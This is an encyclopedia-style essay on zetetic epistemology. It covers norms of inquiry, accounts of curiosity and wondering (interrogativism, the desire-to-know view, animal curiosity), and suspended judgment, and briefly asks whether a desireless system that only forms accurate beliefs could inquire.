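# Norms of Inquiry and Attitudes Toward Questions: Can a System That Only Forms Accurate Beliefs Inquire?

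## What inquiry is and how its norms differ from norms of belief

Inquiry is the process of opening a question, trying to answer it, and then settling it or giving it up. Detectives and scientists inquire as part of their jobs, but most inquiry is more mundane. Jane Friedman (2024), in *inquiry in epistemology*, describes an ordinary morning in which someone looks at the clock, checks a second pantry for tea, wonders whether there is time for a run, and finds a lost pencil behind a jar on the counter. Each of these is a small inquiry with its own question.

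Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Epistemologists have written much more about what a person should believe given the evidence than about how the person should look for evidence. In the past decade or so, a growing number of them have turned to inquiry itself. Their field is called zetetic epistemology, from a Greek verb meaning "seek", and it concerns which questions to open, how to pursue them and when to close them.

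### Propositions, questions, credences and norms

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which are different sentences that express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be the case. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection, since nearly everyone believes that they have a head and hardly anyone is thinking about it. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is a mental state with a proposition as its object. Hope and fear are also propositional attitudes, and one person may hope that a proposition is true while another fears that it is.

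Questions are harder to pin down. A question is not the same thing as an interrogative sentence, since "What time is it?" has translations that express the same question, and it is not the act of asking either, since plenty of questions go unasked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* begins its survey of theories with an idea from the logician Charles Hamblin, who held in 1973 that a question sets up a choice among propositions, namely the ones that count as answers to it. On this approach one can identify a question with the set of its possible answers. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" comes out as

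{there was a quorum, there was no quorum}

and "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", on its most natural reading, as a set of three. An answer can be false and still belong to the set. Theorists disagree about what else belongs there ("I don't know" is a reply to "Who is coming for dinner?" but hardly an answer), though the rough idea is clear enough.

A complete answer picks out one member of the set, while a partial answer only narrows the choice. In *Norms of Inquiry*, Haziza gives an example of a partial answer, in which someone hunting for keys learns that they are either in the drawer or in the backpack. A question's presuppositions are whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. The question about the quorum presupposes that the meeting took place.

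Belief as described so far is all or nothing, whereas a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a player needs to roll a double one with two dice. The chance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.03, so an onlooker who knows the odds will have a credence of about 0.03 that the player rolls it and 0.97 that she doesn't. The two credences add up to 1 because exactly one of these outcomes must happen. Friedman, who gives this example, points out that the onlooker can be this confident and still reasonably treat the matter as undecided until the dice land. So high confidence in an answer seems to be different from outright belief in it.

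A norm is a standard for what one ought to do, may do or must not do, rather than a description of what people do. The norm against believing rumours on thin evidence holds even though people often break it. Epistemic norms, in the traditional sense, govern forming, holding and revising beliefs, as in "Believe only what your evidence supports". Zetetic norms govern inquiring, as in "Look where the answer is likely to be". In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, Domínguez likewise distinguishes norms for acts of inquiry from norms for beliefs and their formation. Whether zetetic norms are also "epistemic" in some wider sense is disputed.

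### The course of an inquiry

The most useful overview of the topic is Friedman's *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020). She imagines walking along a waterfront and wondering why everyone's boat has a name starting with "S.S." She is curious but busy with her walk, so she doesn't pursue the question. The next week she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she decides against the prefix.

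She lays this story out on a line with three points, A, B and C, and four numbered intervals around them.

| Point or interval | What happens | In the "S.S." story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question has not come up | She has never thought about the prefix |
| A | The inquirer opens the question | She wonders about it on her walk |
| 2 | The question stays open, but she does nothing about it | She walks on, and days go by |
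| B | Active pursuit begins | She has a boat to name and sets out to find the answer |
| 3 | Active pursuit continues | She searches online |
| C | The inquirer settles the question | She comes to believe that "S.S." stands for "steam screw" |
| 4 | The question stays settled | She leaves the prefix off her canoe |

Many inquiries depart from this pattern. Most questions never get past interval 1, because nobody thinks of them. Curiosity can lapse within a minute. An inquirer can get bored or die before reaching C. She can also reach C without passing B, if she finds the answer by accident. Reaching C is not the same as succeeding, because Friedman counts a question as settled when the inquirer comes to believe an answer to it, even if that answer is false.

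It is less clear where on the line inquiry begins. Haziza requires both an inquiring attitude, such as curiosity, and an action taken because of it. Someone who merely wonders whether there is beer in the fridge is not yet inquiring, and neither is someone who opens the fridge door to exercise an arm. Haziza therefore places the start at B. Friedman grants that, in a sense, a curious person who does nothing is not inquiring, but she thinks the question is already an object of inquiry for that person in some minimal way. On either account, someone who forms a true belief without having wanted to know anything has not thereby inquired.

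### Which norms apply where

Opening a question, at A, means coming to have an attitude such as curiosity or wondering towards it. Some questions seem bad to open, such as those a person's evidence already settles or those she knows she can never answer. Friedman also asks about questions with false presuppositions, such as how many people attended Hillary Clinton's presidential inauguration in January 2017. There may also be rules of coherence among open questions. A person who wonders whether Joe or Ali went to the party should presumably also wonder about at least one of them in particular. We can also fault a person in interval 1 if the question had not occurred to her but should have.

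The difficulty at B is a shortage of time and attention. If even faint curiosity is enough to open a question, everyone has a long list of open questions, from life's great mysteries to where a pencil went, and nobody can pursue more than a few at once. Friedman calls this a bottleneck. She lists several considerations for choosing which questions to pursue, including how curious the person is, how valuable the answer would be, how likely the investigation is to succeed and how hard it would be. She offers no formula for weighing them, and there probably isn't one.

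Once someone is actively pursuing a question, most of the norms are about strategy. Suppose she is in the living room and wants to know whether the stove is off. She could walk to the kitchen. She could also drive to the office, phone a neighbour who has a key, and ask him to check the stove and post her the answer. Or she could start building a device that sees through the wall. All three methods might lead her to the truth and leave her final belief equally well supported, but only walking to the kitchen is a sensible way to find out. A theory that evaluated only the belief would miss this difference in the quality of the inquiry.

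Epistemologists have long studied the questions that arise at C. Was the evidence good enough to justify believing that "S.S." stands for "steam screw"? How certain should she have been? Does the belief amount to knowledge? Would a guess have been all right? They have also long studied when to keep or revise a belief, which belongs to interval 4, but they have done much less work on A and B.

On the "S.S." question, the traditional norms of belief apply mainly to C, but they also apply to everything else she could form a belief about along the way. During the days between A and C she sees streets, people and pigeons, and these norms govern any beliefs she forms about them. Norms of belief and norms of inquiry can therefore apply to the same person at the same moment, so they can conflict.

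### The doxastic and the zetetic paradigm

Friedman calls the traditional outlook the "doxastic paradigm", from the Greek for belief or opinion. Within it, epistemic norms apply almost exclusively to beliefs and belief-like states such as credence and knowledge. An example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, which Friedman discusses in her 2024 chapter, shows what these norms leave out. A man hears a strange noise behind him, turns round to find out what it was, and sees a cat. Kelly thinks that turning round and believing the cat made the noise were both rational, but in different ways. Turning round was a good means to a goal the man happened to have, while the belief was epistemically rational because of the evidence in front of him. By the same reasoning, an incurious man who never turned round would have made no epistemic mistake.

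This is nearly the default view. The best-known theories of justification are evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, and reliabilism, on which it is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Both are theories about beliefs, and neither directly covers where to look or what to ask.

Under the zetetic paradigm, epistemic norms cover the whole line from A to C. Friedman calls the move to this paradigm "taking the zetetic turn". In *Zetetic Epistemology*, this is a fairly modest move, which means accepting that epistemic norms apply to more than belief formation and that norms of inquiry are by and large epistemic. The phrase has since taken on a stronger meaning. In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Falbo (2023) uses it for the view that all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry.

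Friedman's main reason for the modest version is that there is no sharp line between learning by accident and learning on purpose. Sometimes a person gets evidence without seeking it, as when she smells coffee in the morning. At other times she seeks it, as when she goes downstairs and knocks on a door to find out whether a colleague is at work. The astronomer John Herschel made much the same point in 1831, when he suggested that observation and experiment might better be called passive and active observation. If the two kinds of learning are continuous, it is odd for epistemologists to evaluate what someone learns by accident but ignore what she does to learn on purpose.

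That argument has some force, but it doesn't settle the matter. Falbo, in *The Zetetic*, notes that brushing one's teeth has oral hygiene as its goal, yet nobody concludes that a special "oral-hygiene normativity" governs the brushing. Inquiry might likewise have an epistemic goal and be subject only to ordinary practical norms. Falbo also describes a napper who is woken by a loud bang and immediately believes that there was a loud noise. That belief is perfectly rational even though no inquiry led to it, and a great many beliefs are like it. The example counts against the claim that all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry, but not against the modest version, which keeps norms of belief and adds others. Both sides can accept that some ways of acting at A and B are better than others, while disagreeing about what kind of "better" this is.

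### From Hookway to the current debate

Philosophers have long written about inquiry. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can search for what virtue is without already knowing what it is. According to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptics suspended judgment on everything and kept investigating. The American pragmatists made inquiry central to their philosophy, and the logician Jaakko Hintikka later developed a theory of knowledge built on asking and answering questions.

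The present debate descends directly from a 2006 chapter by Christopher Hookway, who worked in the pragmatist tradition. Hookway criticised what he already called a "doxastic paradigm" and proposed to treat epistemology as a theory of inquiry instead. Its core question would be "how it is possible to be good at inquiry", as quoted in Bruce Russell's review of *Epistemology Futures*, the volume in which the chapter appeared. Knowledge would remain important, partly because it is a resource for further inquiries. Russell agreed that epistemologists should broaden their scope to include good investigation, but saw no reason for them to turn away from the study of knowledge and justification.

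Hookway adds in *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic virtue* that an inquiry can go wrong because the inquirer fails to raise an important question or because she raises too many questions. Credulous people tend to ask too few, and overcautious people too many. A good inquirer's skill therefore shows partly in the questions that never occur to her, and it would be hard to judge that skill from a list of her beliefs.

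Friedman's papers turned the proposal into a research programme. She began in 2013 with attitudes that have questions as their objects, then connected suspended judgment and belief to inquiry in 2017 and 2019. *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) argues that norms of inquiry conflict with some widely accepted norms of belief, and much of the later literature responds to it. Thorstad's *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021) replies that the two sets of norms are answers to different types of question. Falbo argues that norms of inquiry are practical. By contrast, Christoph Kelp, whose 2021 book Falbo discusses, compares inquiry to chess. On his view, knowledge is the aim that makes inquiry what it is, just as checkmate is for chess, and epistemic norms are the rules for reaching knowledge.

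These writers mostly have human beings in mind, who routinely open, pursue and settle questions. But suppose something handled C as well as anyone could, with accurate beliefs and exactly the confidence its evidence warranted, yet never opened a question or set out to answer one. Could it still be inquiring?

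## Curiosity and wondering as attitudes toward questions

A person can lack an answer to a question without having the question open. To use Deigan's example from *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*, nearly everyone is completely undecided about whether they have eaten an even or an odd number of grapes in their lives, but hardly anyone wonders about it. Two people could both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even while only one of them is curious, so a complete list of someone's beliefs and credences would not show which questions she has open. Philosophers disagree about what curiosity adds to uncertainty.

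### Having a question

In *Wondering on and with Purpose*, Drucker (2022) holds that a person has a question when she has an attitude that would make it sincere for her to ask it. We can ask whether someone was sincere when she said that she wanted Ethiopian food, because she might lack the attitude her remark expresses. It makes no sense to ask whether she sneezed sincerely. Questions, like statements, can be sincere or insincere. A speaker at a rally who shouts "Is this not the greatest president in the history of the country?" utters a question without having it.

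Curiosity and wondering are both attitudes toward questions, and Drucker argues that either can occur without the other. A teacher rushing to submit her grades notices a gash on a friend's hand. She is curious how it got there but has no time to wonder about it. Another person, who has mislaid his phone, passes the time by wondering whether the word "power" is Romance or Germanic. The "-er" looks Germanic, but then he remembers the French "pouvoir". He isn't curious about the answer, since any other puzzle would have occupied him just as well. Both of them could still ask their questions sincerely.

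Someone can understand a question without wondering about it. Teague (2024), in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, suggests that understanding a question means knowing what would completely or partly answer it and how those answers bear on other questions. A poker player understands the question of which card her opponent drew if she knows that "the ace of spades" would be a complete answer, that "the ace of spades or the queen of hearts" would be a partial one, and that the answer matters to whether she should raise, call or fold. A spectator could know all of this and not care which card it was. Friedman calls attitudes such as curiosity and wondering "interrogative attitudes", and according to Deigan, Friedman takes each of them to be a kind of asking in thought. The player, unlike the spectator, asks the question in this sense. Friedman doesn't analyze wondering any further, and she may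 think that nobody can.

### The case for interrogativism

Interrogativism is the view that curiosity and wondering have questions as their contents, much as beliefs have propositions as theirs. The name comes from *Curious to Know* (Haziza 2022), which argues against the view. According to interrogativists, someone who is curious why dogs bark has an attitude to that question itself, rather than a belief or desire about something else, such as her own knowledge.

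Friedman argues for this at length in her 2013 paper *Question-Directed Attitudes*, where she also counts suspended judgment as an attitude toward questions. She starts from grammar. Alice can wonder whether the bus is running on time, but she can't wonder *that* it is running on time (except in the old-fashioned sense of "be amazed"). Nor can she investigate that Carl left the party, or be curious that dogs wag their tails. "Know" and "remember" allow both forms. Alice can know who ate the last slice of pizza and can also know that John ate it. Philosophers can therefore explain the first kind of knowledge through the second. Alice knows who ate the slice because she knows, of some particular person, that he did. Wondering can't be explained this way, since there is no proposition that Alice wonders.

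Friedman herself thinks this evidence is only suggestive. Alice can also wonder "about the bus", which is not obviously a question. Several of the expressions, such as "curious about" and "inquire into", need a preposition, and English doesn't allow "that" after those prepositions. The missing constructions may therefore reflect a quirk of English and nothing about curiosity. The expressions can also take propositions that are explicitly labeled as such, as when Alice is curious about the proposition that dogs wag their tails. And a preposition can connect almost any attitude to a question. Alice may have beliefs about who robbed the bank, but no one concludes from this that beliefs have questions as their contents.

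She therefore turns from the words to the attitudes. Suppose Bill is curious whether Alice ate the last slice, and Carol is curious who ate it. If they learn that John did, both will be satisfied. If they learn just that Alice didn't, only Bill will be satisfied. Their attitudes are related as the two questions are, which is what we would expect if the questions are the contents of the attitudes. This supports interrogativism, but not decisively. If Bill instead wanted to *know whether* Alice ate the slice and Carol wanted to *know who* did, those two desires would be related in the same way.

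Friedman also argues, in a passage Teague quotes and tries to answer, that a person can grasp a question without being able to think about its possible answers. The question of what caused the Big Bang can be treated as a sentence with a gap in it, "___ caused the Big Bang". A person needs a concept of something that could fill the gap to have a thought about a possible answer, but not to grasp the question. So someone could lack the concepts for every possible answer and still wonder what the cause was. If so, her wondering can't consist of attitudes to the answers.

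Teague replies that she must at least have partial answers in mind, such as that the cause was something consistent with everything she already knows. Otherwise it is unclear what her wondering involves beyond repeating a sentence to herself. Teague also considers Aristotle, who wonders about the first cause of the cosmos but has no concept of a quantum fluctuation. If he learned modern physics, he would presumably accept a quantum fluctuation as a possible answer to what he had been wondering about. Teague concludes that wondering must involve a desire, because something a person cannot conceive of can still satisfy their desire. But an interrogativist can explain the case at least as simply: Aristotle was wondering about a question, and its possible answers don't depend on which ones he could think of.

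### Curiosity as a desire to know

The older and more familiar view is that to be curious is to want to know. Haziza splits it into two claims, that curiosity is a desire and that only knowledge satisfies it. The evidence for the first claim is that curiosity motivates people, varies in strength, arises when they feel that they lack something, and can be frustrated or satisfied. Anger has some of these features, but nothing satisfies anger in the same sense. A lottery example supports the second claim. A ticket holder may believe, truly and with good reason, that her ticket has lost, but she can still be curious whether it won because she doesn't yet know. True and justified belief is apparently not enough to end her curiosity.

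In its simple form, the view has obvious counterexamples, and Haziza refines it to deal with three of them.

- Someone who urgently needs medicine wants to know whether the pharmacy is open, but she isn't curious about it. So curiosity must be an *intrinsic* desire, which is a desire for knowledge for its own sake.
- People can want to keep the knowledge they have, and this isn't curiosity either. So curiosity must be a desire to *come to* know, to pass from ignorance to knowledge.
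- In a case of Friedman's, there is a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. A person may be very curious about the contents and still say that she doesn't want to know. Haziza compares her to a dieter who wants chocolate but wants even more to avoid the calories. So curiosity need only be a *some-things-considered* desire, one that other desires may outweigh.

On the refined view, to be curious who won a game is to have an intrinsic, some-things-considered desire to come to know who won. The content of this desire is a proposition about oneself, that one comes to know who won. Haziza and the interrogativists disagree about the content of curiosity, but both can agree that knowledge, or something close to it, satisfies it.

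Haziza also offers linguistic evidence that earlier writers had overlooked. People say they are curious *to do* things, such as to meet the new neighbours or to see a brother's flat, and it sounds contradictory to add that they don't want to. "I'm curious to ask Ann for a ride home" sounds odd until we learn that the speaker wants to see how Ann will react. Haziza concludes that to be curious to do something is to want to do it in order to know something. A person who is curious what Ann is doing can also deny being curious to *see* what Ann is doing, but can't sensibly deny being curious to *know*. And nobody is "curious to guess" who won, presumably because guessing doesn't bring knowledge.

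Interrogativists need to explain these patterns. They might say that curiosity causes a desire to know but isn't itself one. Inan (2016) describes the relation roughly this way in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, where sufficiently strong curiosity produces a desire to know, to understand or to have new experiences. That would explain why curiosity and the desire usually occur together, but not why "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know" sounds like a contradiction, since a cause can fail to have its usual effect. The linguistic evidence supports Haziza's view more, although Friedman's warning against inferring the nature of an attitude from the grammar of a word applies here too.

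The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb has proposed a way for both sides to be right. He holds that curiosity is a desire that knowledge satisfies, but that its content is just a question. Haziza objects that Ann's desire to *know* what Bob is doing differs from a desire to *see* what he is doing, because different things would satisfy them. If the content of each were just the question "What is Bob doing?", they would be the same desire.

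### Do animals want to know?

The main argument for interrogativism concerns animals and infants. A desire to know is metacognitive, a thought about one's own thinking. Many animals and very young children seem to be curious, but it is doubtful that they can think about their own knowledge. So, the argument goes, their curiosity can't be a desire to know. To have an attitude toward the question of where the food is, an animal must be able to represent food and places, but it doesn't need a concept of knowledge.

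There is plenty of evidence that animals behave in ways that look like curiosity, and *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) collects much of it. Rats that had gone without food for 24 hours explored the fresh bedding in their cages before they touched the food. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will cross an electrified floor, despite painful shocks, to explore somewhere new. Octopuses handle plastic toys as often when they are full as when they are hungry, so they are probably not mistaking the toys for prey. Rhesus monkeys give up some of their juice to learn the outcome of a gamble, even when the information is of no use to them. It is less clear what goes on inside the animals, and *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) treats the mechanisms as an open question.

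Carruthers (2018) proposed that animals and humans share a basic attitude of questioning that doesn't depend on language and isn't a combination of beliefs and desires. His later paper *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* illustrates the idea with a female chimpanzee who hears a threatening grunt. If the alpha male is threatening an adolescent, activity in her brain that represents "the alpha will win" quickly passes a threshold, and she loses interest. If the second-ranking male is threatening the alpha, the representations of the two outcomes inhibit each other, and neither passes the threshold. This produces an attitude with the content "who will win", and she looks up to watch.

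Carruthers has given two answers to the worry that curiosity requires metacognition because an animal must notice its own ignorance before it can become curious. His first was that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing that ignorance. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2021) instead proposes that the brain has a separate signal for ignorance, which competes with the signals for particular outcomes. This has the advantage of explaining why curiosity often starts at once, rather than only after the other signals have failed to reach their threshold. The signal does represent ignorance, but only to trigger curiosity, and an animal can have it without any conception of minds.

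Haziza thinks the whole argument begs the question. We readily say that a cat is curious, but we also readily say that it wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about its own perception. Carruthers points to animals sniffing at unfamiliar objects and walking around them. If a person did the same, we would say that she was curious and also that she wanted to know what the object was. Anyone who accepts the first description for animals but rejects the second, on the grounds that wanting to know takes more sophisticated concepts, has already assumed that being curious and wanting to know are different.

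Haziza proposes that an animal can desire knowledge without having a concept of it. Everyone in the debate agrees that a curious cat can in some way detect that it lacks a piece of information, act to get it, and stop once it has it. Haziza thinks this is enough for a desire to know. Carruthers's 2021 revision makes this reply more persuasive. If a signal in the brain can represent ignorance in an animal that has no concept of ignorance, it is hard to see why a desire couldn't be directed at knowledge in an animal that has no concept of knowledge.

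Nagel reaches a similar conclusion by asking what curious animals find rewarding, and proposes that curiosity is an appetite for surprise. Animals learn largely by correcting their predictions, so they gain knowledge when events go against their expectations. Information alone isn't enough to reward them. A television showing random static produces an enormous amount of information in the technical sense, because no one can predict the next arrangement of dots. But it is boring to watch, because no one has particular expectations about where the dots will be, and so no one is surprised. A dark room is boring too, because there is nothing left to learn about it. An octopus can feel surprise without reflecting on its mind, and because surprise leads it to knowledge, Nagel argues that its appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge.

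Carruthers has dropped questions from his account of curiosity. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* he argues that even a simple question requires general concepts such as *what*, *where* and *when*, which may be too demanding for a bee. Questions also fit badly with gradual learning. If a rat pup in a new maze were asking "What is around here?", the first corner it sniffed would give it an answer, yet it keeps exploring and loses interest only gradually. A more complicated question would fit the behaviour better, perhaps one about which landmarks the pup must learn in order to find its way later, but a rat is unlikely to be asking itself that. On the new theory, the signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. These actions seem attractive to the animal, and what it learns from them is rewarding. One can say that a question is implicit in this process, but Carruthers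 thinks that saying so explains nothing further.

The main argument for interrogativism was that the desire-to-know view demands too much of animals, and the same complaint now applies to interrogativism itself. Interrogativists could lower the standard for having a question as the content of an attitude, so that a rat meets it, but then Haziza can lower the standard for desiring knowledge in the same way. Or they could restrict their view to creatures that do represent questions, such as adult humans. They would then have to rely on cases like the Big Bang instead of the rats and octopuses.

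### Wondering as an activity

Drucker accepts that curiosity is probably a desire, since one can say "Satisfy my curiosity: what did she tell you?", but concludes that wondering is an activity, something like thinking a matter over. No one says "Satisfy my wondering", and learning the answer ends wondering without satisfying it. Wondering also takes time, as in the example of the teacher with the grades. "Wondering whether bats evolved from mice" is a good reply to "What were you doing just now?", while "Wanting to know whether bats evolved from mice" is a strange one.

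On this account, to wonder about a question is to consider enough of its possible answers, testing them for truth or plausibility rather than just letting them cross one's mind. The person must consider them *as* answers to that question. Suppose someone wonders whether Hakeem and Lev will be at a party, and they happen to be the two friends she spoke to most recently. She is not thereby wondering whether the two friends she spoke to most recently will be there. Mechanisms in her mind guide the process, and their function is to improve her beliefs about the answers. For example, they bring the likelier answers to mind and keep her on each one long enough to make some progress. The wondering stops, at the latest, when she is consciously certain that she has the complete answer.

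On Drucker's account, wondering doesn't require a desire to know. Drucker compares it to running. A runner chooses to run, but her gait adjusts in many small ways that save energy without her choosing them or wanting to save energy. Similarly, a person can start wondering for fun, and the mechanisms will guide her towards better beliefs whether or not she cares about having them. People usually wonder because they want to know, which is why it sounds odd to say "I wonder who will win the election, but I don't want to know". It stops sounding odd when there is another motive, such as boredom. Wondering doesn't require a special feeling either, and Drucker suggests that a being with no conscious experience could perhaps wonder.

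Teague accepts that the man thinking about "power" may not want to know the answer, but he is comparing words and weighing evidence, which suggests he at least wants to understand the question better. To show that Drucker has left something out, Teague imagines a pill that makes a voice speak in one's head. The voice asks what justice is, proposes that it is whatever the mighty desire, refutes this, and moves on to another proposal. Someone who has unknowingly swallowed the pill considers many possible answers through a process its makers designed to improve her beliefs, but she isn't wondering what justice is. A tired student who nods along as her teacher goes through the options isn't really wondering either, even if she wants to learn the answer. According to Teague, people who are really wondering come up with the possibilities themselves, from their own grasp of the question, and their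 effort expresses a desire to understand.

In the pill case, it does seem to matter whether the possible answers come from the person or from somewhere else, but it doesn't follow that a desire makes the difference. Drucker could add that the person must produce the possible answers from her own understanding and relate them to her other beliefs. The victim of the pill would then not count as wondering, and the account still wouldn't mention desire. Teague's main reason for bringing in desire is that it would explain why people make the extra effort. That explanation is plausible for human beings, but it may not be the only possible one.

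Deigan argues that wondering is a desire of the same kind as a craving. Friedman had pointed out that she wants to know many things about the origins of the universe without currently wondering about each of them. Deigan replies that a person can likewise want to read a whole shelf of novels without currently yearning to read each one. Cravings also come in episodes, so "I'm craving chocolate" is as natural as "I'm wondering where my keys are". Nobody craves on command either, and "Wonder where my keys are!" is about as strange an instruction as "Crave chocolate!", although "Consider where my keys might be!" is sensible. Deigan thinks the man with no phone has given himself a short-lived appetite for the answer, just as someone who plays a game for exercise soon finds that she wants to win.

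Deigan's comparison of wondering to craving explains well why people can't wonder at will. Oddly, it would also mean that wondering is never irrational, if a traditional view is right that cravings may be inconvenient or unhealthy but never irrational. A norm against opening certain questions would then have to govern something other than wondering, such as the decision to pursue them.

### What all inquirers have in common

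An inquirer may have any of these attitudes, but Gaultier (2026), in *What is it to have an inquisitive attitude?*, assumes that there is one every inquirer must have. Gaultier examines four candidates: doubt, curiosity, the desire for knowledge or something like it, and wondering. The test is whether having the attitude is necessary and sufficient for being in an inquisitive state of mind about a question. Doubt, curiosity and desire fail, and Gaultier finds wondering a more complex case.

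The examples above may explain these results. The person who needs medicine inquires without being curious when she phones the pharmacy to find out whether it is open. Teague describes a student in an algebra exam who badly wants to know the answer to the last question, but deliberately keeps it out of her mind while she hurries through the earlier ones to leave time for it. Her desire explains why she hurries, but she isn't yet asking the question. Wondering is a better candidate because it includes thinking about the question. But Drucker thinks that we wonder using only the evidence we already have, and that wondering is often only the first stage of an inquiry. The person who goes straight to the phone may never consider the possible answers.

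### Curiosity and wondering without desires

Suppose now that a system has no desires. Whether it could be curious or wonder depends on which account is correct.

| Account | What the attitude or activity requires | Possible without desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Haziza on curiosity | An intrinsic desire to come to know | No |
| Nagel on curiosity | An appetite for surprise | No |
| Carruthers on questioning | A desire-like attitude to a question, which motivates a search | No, if "desires" includes states like this one |
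| *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* | Attraction to investigating, and reward from learning | No, for the same reason |
| Friedman on interrogative attitudes | Asking the question in thought | Unclear |
| Drucker on wondering | Considering possible answers, with mechanisms that serve to improve one's beliefs | Yes |
| Teague on wondering | Considering possible answers out of a desire to understand | No |
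| Deigan on wondering | A craving to know | No |

An attitude can have a question as its content and still be a motivating state, as curiosity is for Carruthers. So although interrogativism removes the desire to know from the content of curiosity, it doesn't show that a system that only forms accurate beliefs can be curious. Friedman's position is less clear, because she doesn't define asking in thought as a desire but does write that an inquiring subject is always in some goal-directed state of mind. A system with no goals would therefore not be inquiring in her sense, even if it could be curious.

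Drucker's account is the only one that clearly gives a positive answer, and only for wondering. Drucker thinks curiosity is a desire, so the system could wonder about a question but never be curious about it. This conclusion depends partly on what "desire" means. Teague admits that Drucker's guiding mechanisms might be what other philosophers would call desires, namely states whose function is to bring about better beliefs, whether or not the creature represents this as its aim. If so, a system with these mechanisms has desires of a minimal sort.

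It would also matter where the possible answers come from. A system that only rates hypotheses supplied by someone else resembles the person who has swallowed the pill. But if a system produces hypotheses from its own understanding of the question and checks them against everything else it believes, the comparison fails, and Teague would have to show that doing this already involves wanting to understand.

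## Suspended judgment and open questions

Epistemologists traditionally recognise three stances on whether something is so: believing it, disbelieving it (believing that it is not so) and suspending judgment. Suspended judgment is the hardest to define, and its definition affects whether a system that only forms accurate beliefs can suspend judgment. If suspending judgment is just not having a belief, the system suspends judgment on everything it has no view about, as a stone does. If suspending judgment is already a way of inquiring, a system that can't inquire can't suspend judgment.

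### More than lacking a belief

On the simplest definition, suspending judgment is *non-belief*, the state of believing neither a proposition nor its negation. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues against this definition using the question of whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. Until a moment ago, hardly any reader believed that he did or that he didn't, but they weren't suspending judgment about it, because they had never considered the question. Non-belief is too easy to achieve. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood has remarked that even rocks and numbers are in a state of non-belief.

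Suspending judgment takes more than considering a question and having no belief about the answer. Friedman asks us to imagine two readers who consider whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The other starts working it out from what he knows about Friedman, but a plumber arrives and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has suspended judgment. Considering the question isn't strictly necessary either, since a blow to the head could in principle leave someone agnostic about it.

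Resisting belief is not enough to make someone agnostic. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see because he can't bear to think about them. He isn't agnostic, because he is avoiding the subject and has no interest in the truth about it.

A more careful definition excludes him by requiring non-belief for epistemic reasons, such as weak evidence. Suppose a man is agnostic about Martians because he thinks there is no way to find out whether they exist. NASA then announces that it has developed a test but has no results yet. He no longer has his original reason, but he doesn't stop being agnostic the moment he hears the news, so the reason was not part of what made him agnostic. Non-belief alone can't make him agnostic now, and nothing else about him has changed, so Friedman infers that some further feature was there from the start. The definition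 also seems to exclude people who suspend judgment for non-epistemic reasons, such as a fan who thinks it unlucky to have an opinion on whether his team will win.

Friedman concludes that the missing feature is an attitude that either expresses the person's indecision or is that indecision. The attitude need not be perfectly balanced, since an agnostic can lean one way. She argues by elimination and grants that she hasn't eliminated every possible definition. She also leaves open whether the attitude is a new kind of state or something familiar, such as a belief about one's own ignorance.

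Some philosophers take the second option. Sean Crawford proposed that a person suspends judgment about a proposition when she correctly believes that she neither believes nor disbelieves it. Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, thinks this is nearly right. He imagines Ada, who says she is suspending judgment about whether her flight will be delayed. Five minutes before departure, she hears that the plane needs an hour of repairs, but she still says she is suspending judgment. She has clearly gone wrong, but Crawford's definition doesn't explain why, since a true belief about one's own lack of belief doesn't commit anyone to responding to evidence. Masny therefore adds that the person must intend to reach a judgment.

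Raleigh (2021) also defends a belief-based account in *Suspending is believing*, partly because it easily explains how evidence can make suspending judgment rational. Evidence bears on beliefs, and it is less clear how it could bear on a wholly different kind of attitude. But McGrath points out in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* that a juror can obey an instruction to suspend judgment until the end of the trial without having any belief about how good her evidence is. Someone can also believe that the evidence about God is poor on both sides and, perhaps irrationally, believe in God anyway.

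### From suspending to inquiring and back

If a person's evidence is too weak to support a belief, she shouldn't have the belief, but this doesn't explain why she should take up an attitude of suspended judgment instead of simply having no view. Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* that the point of suspending judgment is to inquire. She holds that someone is inquiring into a question if and only if she is suspending judgment on it.

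"Inquiring" is used broadly here. The question must be on the person's "research agenda", meaning that she aims to answer it, even if only weakly, and is sensitive to information that bears on it. She need not be doing anything to answer it. The woman who wonders on her walk why the boats have "S.S." in their names is already inquiring.

Friedman argues as follows that inquirers always suspend judgment.

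1. It sounds terrible to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won."
2. The combination is possible, though. Someone may know that her keys are in her tennis bag, forget this for a while, and spend twenty minutes wondering where they are. So the conflict must be between what she is doing and what she ought to do. Friedman proposes an "Ignorance Norm", on which one ought not to inquire into a question, or be curious about it, when one knows the answer.
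3. A person who breaks this norm is treating the same question as closed and as open. Her knowledge closes it, so her curiosity must involve some attitude that keeps it open and conflicts with knowing.
4. The most straightforward candidate is suspended judgment. Knowing an answer involves believing it, and believing an answer while suspending judgment on the question is incoherent in much the same way as believing two contradictory things.
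5. Curiosity, wondering and all other forms of inquiring therefore involve suspended judgment.

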